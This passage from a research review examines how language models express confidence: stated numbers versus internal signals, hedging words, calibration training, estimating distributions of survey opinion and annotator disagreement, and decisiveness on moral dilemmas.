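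Each predictor picks out a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but does not use it when it states a number.

Perpendicular directions don't by themselves show that the two signals are unrelated. If $u$ and $v$ are the directions and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together, the covariance of the two readings is

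$$\text{Cov}(u\cdot h,\; v\cdot h) = u^{\top}\Sigma\, v$$

which can be large even when $u \cdot v = 0$. Height and weight are separate axes on a chart, but tall people still tend to be heavier. The stronger evidence is that Miao and Ungar could move one signal without the other. By steering along the confidence direction, they shifted the average confidence of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, without the model attempting the problems at all. When they set the amount of steering for each question from the accuracy predictor, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

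They also report that when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution, confidence and accuracy point in opposing directions in the model's activations, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with self-assessment. But their prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the activations before the model has written anything, so written reasoning can't be the cause. Perhaps the model processes the request differently simply because it has to solve the problem next.

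These results are more compatible than they first appear. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether a particular answer was right, whereas Miao and Ungar mostly asked models whether they *could* solve a problem. A model's stated confidence can come from a stored rating that is poorly aligned with its accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B on trivia. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a predictor using its activations reached up to 0.837.

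### A second judgement or a manner of speaking

Some evidence suggests that models learn to sound confident largely by imitation. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied models whose training data is public. For each stated confidence, they found ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number given. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the number by comparing how training on each text would change the model with how training on the confidence statement would change it.

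Texts about the subject won about 44% of comparisons for OLMo 2 13B (0.78 wins per loss) and about 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version (1.42 wins per loss). So the larger model relied more on texts that were merely about confidence, sometimes in unrelated contexts. The method finds texts by shared words, so if a model had learned a general skill of checking answers from thousands of unrelated examples, it would find few of them. Influence estimates of this kind are also noisy, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge.

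The best evidence that stated confidence reflects a real judgement is that it can separate right answers from wrong ones. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, it did so with an AUROC of about 0.95. A model that always said "90%" couldn't achieve this, though one that just sounded less sure about obscure subjects could partly do so. The same researchers found a much weaker signal in biographies, where stated confidence was only modestly higher for claims the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted.

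The two readings are compatible, since a model can evaluate its answer and then express the result through learned habits about which numbers sound appropriate. In practice, it matters how much the evaluation and the habits each contribute to a given number, and the two readings lead to different predictions on contested questions.

In the promise example, the model says it is wrong to break a promise to help a stranger and gives 60% confidence. If the 60% is a judgement of that answer, it should fall when the experimenter replaces the answer with "not wrong" and asks again. It should also stay about the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. If the 60% is a manner of speaking, it should depend mainly on the topic and tone, so both answers might get 60% because writers usually sound moderate about promises. Models sometimes give high confidence ratings on moral dilemmas without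 having reached a verdict, and those ratings can't be judgements of a verdict.

Even a number that passes both tests would be hard to interpret. As with token probabilities, training can link the model's sense that an answer fits to truth only where training mostly favors true answers. On a moral question, the model might be making a real judgement about how acceptable the answer sounds rather than whether it is true. This can go wrong even for facts, as in Zhao and colleagues' third group, where the models found their own mistake more convincing than the truth.

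### What "how confident are you?" asks

Researchers usually define confidence in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and explains that each one "reflects the probability that the answer is correct". On a trivia question that leaves little room for misunderstanding. On a contested question, "how confident are you?" can mean at least three things:

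- How likely is it that your answer is true?
- How many people, or how many experts, would agree with you?
- How firmly do you hold this opinion?

A person can truthfully give very different confidence figures for the same view, depending on what the figure measures. Someone who firmly believes that eating meat is wrong might say 95% because they expect no argument to change their mind, 20% because they know most people disagree, or 70% because moral philosophy is difficult enough that they could be mistaken. A listener who hears only "95%" might take it as a claim about the evidence.

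Defining confidence as the chance of being correct removes the ambiguity only if the question has a correct answer. A model asked for the probability that aubergines are tasty will still produce a number, which may reflect how many people like them, how firmly the model holds its view, or which numbers it usually gives.

The obvious remedy is to name the target, as in "What percentage of adults in this country would agree?" or "If you answered this question again from scratch, how likely is it that you would reach the same conclusion?" The resulting number can be checked, but it may still be inaccurate. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, different ways of asking for confidence barely correlated, even on factual questions.

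People's expressions of confidence do more than report a probability. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research showing that speakers hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and sound more certain when they want to persuade. They also round numbers to show that they aren't committed to an exact value. The human text that models are trained on contains all these uses. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a similar finding about models, which explain probabilities less often when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious.

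### Ranges, bets and confidence in a probability

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A model might give 50% because it has good evidence on both sides or because it lacks the relevant information. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, call the first case indifference and the second ignorance. To separate them, they ask the model for two probabilities for each answer, a lower one that is the smallest value it considers plausible and an upper one that is the largest it considers defensible. A wider gap between the two expresses less confidence in the model's own probability.

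The lower probabilities $\underline{p}(y)$ can't sum to more than 1. Yang and colleagues measure ignorance by what is left over:

$$\text{imprecision} = 1 - \sum_y \underline{p}(y)$$

If a model gives each of two answers a range of 45% to 55%, its imprecision is 0.10. A range of 10% to 90% for each raises the imprecision to 0.80, though the midpoint is still 50%.

For the ordinary kind of uncertainty, the model is asked to set betting prices on the possible answers. A bet pays $1 if its answer is correct, and the prices must sum to $1. The entropy of the prices indicates how open the question is.

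Yang and colleagues first tested these formats on an invented puzzle in which GPT-5 mini had to infer a rule for scrambling letters from examples. They randomly changed some letters to lower case, so that several outputs were acceptable. Adding more of this noise raised the uncertainty in the betting prices but left the width of the ranges almost unchanged. Giving the model more examples reduced its errors and narrowed the ranges, while its ordinary stated confidence remained too low. The two formats therefore separated ambiguity from ignorance, at least in this purpose-built puzzle.

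The gains were smaller on real questions. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether answers to unambiguous questions are correct, with 200 questions per set and five repeats.

| Model and question set | One stated confidence | Lower and upper probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 |
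| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 |

Ranges helped Gemini by four or five points and made almost no difference to GPT-5. The betting prices were the best of four methods at detecting ambiguous questions. However, the betting prompt included advice to consider alternative interpretations and the possibility of several correct answers. Some of the betting method's advantage may come from that advice, which a researcher could add to any prompt.

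All these tests used questions with known answers. On an open research question, a reader wants to distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence, and a later result could settle the bet. But nothing will settle a bet on whether inheritance tax is fair, so a price of $0.60 on "fair" has no clear meaning. A bet on the result of a poll would work, though it would measure expected agreement with that claim.

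Ranges are also difficult to reward. A range from 0% to 100% always contains the truth but gives the reader no information, so a scoring method has to balance width against accuracy. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) cites earlier proofs that deterministic scoring rules can't make honest reporting the best strategy for such forecasts, and proposes a framework to get around this.

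Researchers can build probability ranges without asking the model for them. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train several slightly different versions of a model and take the lowest and highest probability that any version gives each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it lists all the answers it hasn't ruled out. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. It committed less often when the researchers corrupted the accompanying text. Listing the remaining answers seems sensible for a contested question, but versions trained on the same data may agree because they share the same bias.

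### Hedging words

Most users never ask for a number, so they see words such as "probably" and "I think" instead. Models assign such words roughly the same probabilities as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models' averages followed the same order as in human studies and were close to the human averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People also disagree widely among themselves about that word.

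A model that knows what a hedge means may still use it inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges track sampled variation in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence, they measured how often repeated answers did not contradict it, and averaged this figure over the sentences that used the same hedge. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, "probably" would have a value of 0.8 for that model and task. Each model can mean something different by a hedge, so one that used "perhaps" for near-certainty would count as consistent if it always did so.

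Within a task, the agreement for a sentence typically differed from its hedge's value by 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the values from one task to another, this error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Even the smaller errors are less impressive than they look, because different hedges had similar values.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Without it, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. So readers can infer something about how stable an answer is from whether it is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

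Hedges are probably even harder to interpret on contested questions. The "I think" in "I think the tax is unfair" may mark the claim as an opinion, soften it for a reader who disagrees, or express real doubt. A model could open every answer about abortion with "this is a complex issue" and still take the same side in all 20 runs. A model can also answer bluntly each time but change its answer from one run to the next.

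### Training a model to state accurate confidence

If the information is inside the model and the problem lies in reporting it, training should help. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapt the Brier score for this purpose. The model answers a question and then gives a confidence from 0 to $N$, with a probability $q_i$ of writing the number $i$. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the penalty is

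$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $\eta$ of being correct, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(\eta - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The model can't change the last term, so it does best by always writing the number closest to $\eta$. With a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

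Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and tested them on that set and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. The benefit didn't always carry over to new kinds of question. Qwen's ECE on school maths problems was 0.131 before training and 0.130 after.

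Training also needs examples of questions the model gets wrong. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B each trivia question ten times and trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct. The planned experiment used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples gave a confidence of 95%, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In an unplanned follow-up, adding the questions the model usually got wrong raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the model's stated confidence was then always either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on the trivia questions dropped from 57% to 50%.

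Both methods need an answer key, because they count correct answers. A contested question has no $y$ to put into the formula, and the model learns to predict whatever replaces it. Suppose 70% of judges agree with an answer. If $y$ is the vote of one judge picked at random, the best number to state is 70%, and training teaches the model to predict agreement. If $y$ is the majority vote, it equals 1 every time, and training teaches the model to state 100% on an issue that divides the judges. For a forecast, $y$ can be the eventual outcome, which keeps the original meaning but requires waiting.

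A model could also be trained to state how often its own answers agree, as Li and colleagues note some earlier methods did. This works for any question, with or without an answer key, and "70%" would mean that the model gives the same answer about seven times in ten. A model whose answers nearly always take the same side would then learn to state near-certainty, which would accurately describe how often its answers agree.

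Developers could instead train on factual questions and hope the habit carries over to moral and political ones. The uneven results on new factual questions give little reason to rely on that. The model would probably learn to sound measured on contested questions too, but its training would have included no examples of a justified 70% on those questions.

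## Opinion surveys and tasks on which human judges disagree

The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, includes the question "How important is family in your life?" A language model has no family, so its confidence cannot be the probability that its own answer is right. But researchers can ask a model to estimate the share of people in Germany or Mongolia who choose each option, then compare the estimate with the survey results. For labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech, researchers measure the share who choose each label by giving the same post to several judges.

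### Three ways to express a distribution

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting such shares from a model:

- the token probabilities of the option letters;
- a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, such as "ABBBAAB...", whose letters the researcher counts;
- a stated distribution.

The sequence differs from sampling agreement because a model writing its twentieth letter has the previous 19 in its context and can balance them, which it can't do when each answer comes from a separate run.

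Models were first told how biased a coin was and asked to simulate a flip. Their token probabilities were far from the bias given in the prompt, but the sequences of flips they generated and the percentages they stated were close to it. This is weak evidence about what models know, since a model can state the right percentage by copying it from the prompt.

Survey questions are a better test because the model itself has to supply the share of people who give each answer. The researchers used contentious American survey questions, questions from international surveys, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and some also included the group's answers to related questions. The error is again the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move for the model's distribution to match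 the human one.

| Model | Token probabilities | 30-answer sequence | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which uses no information and has an error of 0.363. For GPT-4, most of the problem was that the probabilities were too concentrated. When the researchers flattened them by raising the temperature, the error fell to 0.273, closing about 86% of the gap to the stated distribution's error. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3, whose error fell only to 0.469.

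Part of the sequences' disadvantage is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how the groups would answer the American and book questions. People's average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions on the same questions. The researchers don't find this reassuring, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party. The models also gave stereotyped answers. When asked to answer as Democrats, they gave "very likely to read" an average of 25%, while the real figure was 12%.

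### Why answering for one person at a time loses the spread

People who simulate surveys with models usually describe one imaginary respondent, take one answer, repeat this for many respondents and pool the results. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions, using 100 respondents defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46, while asking the model once for the whole distribution gave an error of 0.22. Using profiles of the people who had answered each question didn't reduce the error of the pooled answers, which was 0.48.

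The pooled answers varied too little. When the researchers asked the same imaginary respondent the same question 50 times, 57% of the respondent-question combinations they tested produced the same answer every time. Sampling was less accurate than stated distributions even where the model knew little about public opinion. On the 25 questions where the stated distributions were worst, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

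Guessing the most likely answer for each individual can give a bad estimate of a population. Suppose 60% of every demographic group favors answer A. The best guess for each respondent is A, so the pooled guesses put support for A at 100%, which is 40 points too high.

The same thing happens with numerical answers. If $y$ is a person's response and $x$ is everything the model knows about that person, the variation in the population splits into two parts:

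$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

A model that gives its best estimate of each person's response $y$ from their description $x$, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, reproduces only the variance that the descriptions explain. If the descriptions account for 36% of the variance, even perfect estimates will have only 60% of the standard deviation of the real responses.

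In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires, mostly by asking for predictions about individual people and then pooling them. For six leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the answers was between 0.53 and 0.70 times the human one. For Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on data from psychology experiments, it was 0.93 times. Centaur-70B ranked second at matching the population's distribution but 18th at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth at matching the distribution and third at predicting individuals.

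A narrow spread can therefore be a side effect of predicting each person's answer well, and doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to represent human variety. Still, a model can get better at predicting both individual answers and their distribution. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on a broad range of behavioral data, distributional scores improved by 46% to 63% and individual predictions by 4% to 12%.

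More varied answers aren't always more accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeated requests for one travel destination produced almost the same choice each time, while a single stated distribution covered 34 or 35 destinations. Finding out which result is closer to the truth takes data on real travelers.

### The World Values Survey and the reward for flat answers

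Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared token probabilities with stated distributions on the World Values Survey, using three open models of 32 to 72 billion parameters and data from 66 countries and regions. The options have an order, from "very important" to "not at all important", so their alignment score penalizes weight on a distant option more than weight on a neighboring one. If $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or before option $k$, and there are $n$ options, the score for a question is

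$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{people}}(k)\bigr|$$

A perfect match scores 1. When prompts named a country, stated distributions had average scores of 0.843 to 0.875, depending on the model, and token probabilities had average scores of 0.765 to 0.804.

The stated distributions did better than token probabilities because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. On a measure of how close the top answer was to the public's, the two were about equal, with token probabilities slightly ahead for Llama 3.1. The researchers measured spread as entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the weight is on one option and 1 means an even split. People's answers averaged 0.766. With no country in the prompt, stated distributions averaged 0.83 to 0.87, which is a little too flat, and token probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51, which is far too concentrated.

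A model can easily get a good alignment score without any information about people's opinions by giving every option the same probability. Suppose that people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83, while one that gives 100% to the most popular option scores only 0.67.

This probably explains why, when the prompt named no country, the OLMo model's stated distributions matched Mongolia second most closely of all the countries and regions, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options. The last column below shows how much of the error of an evenly spread guess OLMo removed.

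| Country | Score of a flat guess | Score of OLMo's stated distribution | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 7% |

By this measure, OLMo's answers fit Americans much better than Mongolians, even though the two alignment scores are nearly equal. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also reported a surprisingly high score for Mongolia. It suggested that DeepSeek-R1 might have picked up indirect signals about the country from regional media, but flatness is a simpler explanation.

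In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, stated distributions had errors of 0.23 to 0.29, well below the 0.363 of a flat guess that gives every answer equal probability, so they contained real information about the groups. But replacing GPT-4's token probabilities with a flat guess would have achieved more than half of the improvement that came from using its stated distributions. A study that reports only the improvement over token probabilities will therefore make the model look more knowledgeable than it is.

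The prompts also put token probabilities at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues got the stated distribution by asking how a country's answers were distributed, but they took the token probabilities from a prompt that asked for one answer from "a typical respondent" from that country. A model that takes "typical" literally should put all its probability on one option, just as it should always say "heads" when asked for the most likely result of flipping a coin biased toward heads.

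That defense explains the concentration but not the choice of option. On average, the two readings had different top answers on 37% of the questions. If a model states that B is the most common answer among Germans, it should choose B when it answers as a typical German. Some mismatches may be near ties, and the typical answer could be the middle one rather than the most common. Even so, a stated distribution doesn't reliably predict what the model will say when it answers as a respondent.

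Liu and colleagues tried to get both properties by blending the two readings:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

They chose $w$ so that the blend would usually keep the top answer of the token probabilities. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, it did so 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated distributions alone. However, the error against the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The blend may suit someone who wants a distribution that fits the model's own replies, but the stated distribution is a better estimate of public opinion.

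### Hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict how human judges divide over labels. The judges decided whether posts were hate speech, whether they expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotions, and which chatbot replies were more helpful.

If a share $p$ of the judges say yes, the variance of their votes is $p(1-p)$. It is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The researchers checked whether a model's predicted variance was high for the same items as the judges' variance, how far its predicted $p$ was from the real one, and whether it identified the majority label. They compared stated proportions with the shares among ten sampled answers in 120 matched settings. The stated proportions won

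- 95.0% of the comparisons on predicting variance;
- 98.3% of the comparisons on the distance from the real $p$, for items on which the judges were closely divided;
- 28.3% of the comparisons on identifying the majority label.

The wording of the prompts contributed a lot to these lopsided results. The researchers asked what share of judges would say yes to get the stated proportion, but for sampling they asked which label people would most likely choose. As with the coin, a model that follows the sampling prompt perfectly should give the majority label all ten times, so its answers would not show any disagreement among the judges. The wording may also explain why sampling did better on the majority label, since the prompt asked for that label. A fairer test would ask for the vote of one judge picked at random. Sampling would probably still do worse, since GPT-4o rarely varied its answers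 in the study by Jang and colleagues, but the gap might be smaller.

The 98.3% figure has another weakness. On the closely divided items, the models' stated proportions were more accurate than sampling but typically less accurate than a constant answer of 50%. The minority label had between a third and a half of the votes on these items, so the constant answer would be off by at most 17 points. Averaged over model sizes, the stated proportions were off by 19 to 29 points, depending on the task and prompt.

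A constant prediction can't do well on variance, because it doesn't correlate with anything. The 95.0% is therefore better evidence that stated proportions reflect which items divide people. Still, the average correlations with the judges' variance ranged only from 0.06 to 0.42. Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on the vote shares of thousands of items. The better one reached a correlation of 0.55 on hate speech, but neither got above 0.02 on chatbot replies, where the large models averaged 0.10 to 0.18.

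Training on verifiable rewards did the most harm on the items on which judges disagreed most. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1, and smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On the closely divided items, the reasoning models were nearer to the judges' split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed.

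Ordinary chat models did better on the divided items in 70% of comparisons when the prompt asked them to reason step by step, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 reasoned mainly from the labelling guidelines, as if everybody would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary model took the judges' different backgrounds into account. R1's approach would suit a maths problem, where everyone who follows the rules should reach the same answer.

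### Confidence in a label and knowledge of disagreement

Other researchers have found that reasoning models are better calibrated about their own answers. Ni and colleagues see no contradiction, because they regard calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities. In their example, 60% of judges choose one label and 40% choose the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has zero calibration error against that label, but its confidence does not reflect the 40% who disagreed.

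By contrast, the classifier that Baan and colleagues described reproduced the judges' votes exactly but had a worse ECE than an ordinary classifier. Measuring calibration against a majority label can therefore favor a model whose outputs obscure disagreement among judges over one whose outputs reflect it.

A classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall sharply while its predictions stay far from the judges' votes. Baan and colleagues adjusted the temperature of an ordinary classifier, which cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. Its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it matched them almost exactly on fewer items than before. As a realistic standard, they used the votes of 20 judges per item to predict the split among all 100. These predictions were much closer than the classifier's, with or without the adjustment. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the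 classifier's full distribution with the judges' on each item, along with the two distributions' entropies and label rankings.

Stated confidence has the same problem as these classifier probabilities. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, asked two 8-billion-parameter models to label texts for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness and to state a confidence between 0.5 and 1. They treated 80% confidence in "sarcastic" as a prediction that 80% of judges would choose that label. On sarcasm, the predictions were off by 0.39 for Llama 3.1 and 0.42 for Qwen3. On average, 76% of judges agreed with the majority, so a confidence barely above 0.5 on every text would have been off by only about 0.26.

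Higher accuracy didn't guarantee a better match with the judges. Llama labelled sarcasm slightly more accurately than Qwen (53% against 49%), but its confidence correlated less with the judges' shares (0.20 against 0.34). Training on majority labels raised accuracy but pushed many confidence scores towards the extremes. A method that also trained on the judges' shares reduced the sarcasm errors to 0.13 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen.

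That is a large improvement in predicting people's judgments. But, as with any training on judges' votes, the score after training mainly estimates how many judges would agree, even though the model was asked how clear and complete the evidence was. Before the training, a model that was 95% confident in a label chosen by 60% of judges was not necessarily making a mistake, because it had not been asked how many judges would choose that label.

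Variation among a model's repeated answers is also a poor sign of disagreement among people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The rank correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the judges' labels was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on the judges' labels. The mismatch between the large models and the judges was greatest for comments on which no two judges agreed. Inoshita and colleagues warn that judges disagree because they differ in background and perception, whereas repeated answers vary because the program draws tokens at random.

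The same caution applies when each answer is a probability. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how likely one event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic after a highway accident. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 items, and eight reasoning models rated each item 30 times. A model's ratings almost never varied as much as people's.

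The models' typical ratings broadly agreed with people's about what was very likely or very unlikely, but were rarely in the middle of the scale. People did use the middle, and when a new group rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the first group's. Even setting aside their lack of variation, the models therefore missed a stable feature of human judgement.

### How far human disagreement can serve as a yardstick

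Asking a model what share of people give each answer is the best available method for estimating that share, although the share itself has limits as a target. A useful estimate should at least beat a guess that gives every answer an equal share.

Measured disagreement depends partly on the number of judges. If 70% of people would call a post offensive, five randomly chosen judges will all agree about 17% of the time, and three will do so 37% of the time, which makes the post look uncontroversial. With 100 judges, as in the sentence pairs that Baan and colleagues used, the measured share will usually be within nine percentage points of the true one. The emotion labels came from three to five judges per comment, so even a perfect prediction would correlate imperfectly with the recorded disagreement. This noise explains only part of the low correlations that Ni, Inoshita and their colleagues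 found, because the small trained model did twice as well on the same comments.

The distribution of human answers also depends on who is asked. Republicans and Democrats preferred different books, and answers to the World Values Survey are distributed differently in each country. A model can't match every group with one set of percentages, so a claim that it reflects "human disagreement" is incomplete unless it names the group.

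As in the flat-Earth example, judges can disagree even when a question has a clear answer. If a platform's rules plainly forbid a post, the 40% of judges who allowed it may have misread the rules, and R1's assumption that everyone applies the guidelines in the same way would lead to the right label. If the post is borderline, the same 40% is a good reason to send it to a human moderator. Since the vote share can't distinguish these cases, a moderator would need the model to give both the probability that the label is correct under the rules and the share of judges who would choose it.

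## Moral dilemmas and conflicts of values

A moderator unsure about a borderline post can consult the platform's rules, but no such text settles whether someone should help a dying parent end her life. A poll would show only what other people think. Researchers can still measure how firmly a model favors one action over another, usually by sampling.

### Turning replies into moral choices

Many later studies borrow their method from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put together 687 scenarios with an obvious right choice, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario offers two actions.

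A model replies in text, so the researchers have to work out which action the text favors. They define the action likelihood as the total probability of all the texts $s$ that express a preference for action $a$ in scenario $x$:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \,\in\, c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Nobody can list all those texts, so Scherrer and colleagues sampled five or ten replies at a temperature of 1, used a set of rules to match each reply to an action, and calculated the share of replies that matched each action. Earlier sections called the larger of the two shares sampling agreement.

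Small changes in a question can change the answer, so they asked each question in six ways. One form asked for a letter, another asked the model to repeat its chosen action, and a third asked whether it preferred one action to the other, each with the actions in both orders. Averaging over the six forms gives the marginal action likelihood, $\bar p$. If $p_z$ is the distribution under form $z$ and there are $n$ forms, the entropy of the average splits in two, as it did for reasoning paths:

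$$H[\bar p] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_z H[p_z]}_{\text{uncertainty within a wording}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_z \text{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{inconsistency across wordings}}$$

Suppose a model answers "wrong" to the promise question half the time under every form. Its total entropy is 1 bit, all from uncertainty within each form. A second model that always picks whichever action comes first also has a total entropy of 1 bit, but all of it comes from inconsistency between forms, so the model looks perfectly certain under any single form.

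How the researchers handled refusals affects the results. When commercial models declined to answer, the researchers told them not to say that a language model can't answer moral questions. They dropped any remaining invalid replies, and if a model gave no valid reply to some form of a question, they recorded a likelihood of 0.5. A model that always refused would therefore appear to favor neither option.

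### From hesitant models to decisive ones

The 28 models in that survey mostly favored the obvious choice in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even in the clear scenarios, for different reasons. OpenAI's small models were confident under each wording but gave different answers to different wordings, while small models from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure.

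Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, showed clear preferences in most of the ambiguous scenarios, with an average split of roughly 80 to 20 between the two actions. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favor the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that preference training was responsible, which would fit the earlier calculation of how such training amplifies a slight preference. If the companies' raters had similar views, the agreement among these models adds little evidence that the actions they favored were right.

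Decisive answers to ambiguous moral scenarios were unusual in 2023 but have become normal. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models, with 60 replies per scenario and reasoning turned off. Newer models from most companies were more decisive than older ones, and they usually favored the action that followed a moral rule such as "do not break the law".

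The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. They counted a model as agreeing with people if both favored breaking the rule, both opposed it, or both were between 40% and 60%. The stronger models tended to agree with people more often, but the highest score, from GPT-4o mini, was only 13 of the 20. GPT-5.1 agreed on nine.

The larger difference was in how divided the answers were. In 60% of the scenarios, between 30% and 70% of people supported breaking the rule. For the Claude 4.5 and GPT models, the share of replies that supported breaking it was in that range in at most 20% of the scenarios.

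Sauter and Schirmer penalized misplaced certainty with cross-entropy, the same average penalty used in pretraining, but applied to predicting people's choices instead of the next token. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.44 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.76. A model that split its replies evenly on every scenario would score 0.69, a better score than any of the 22 models achieved. This assumes natural logarithms, as the size of the reported scores suggests.

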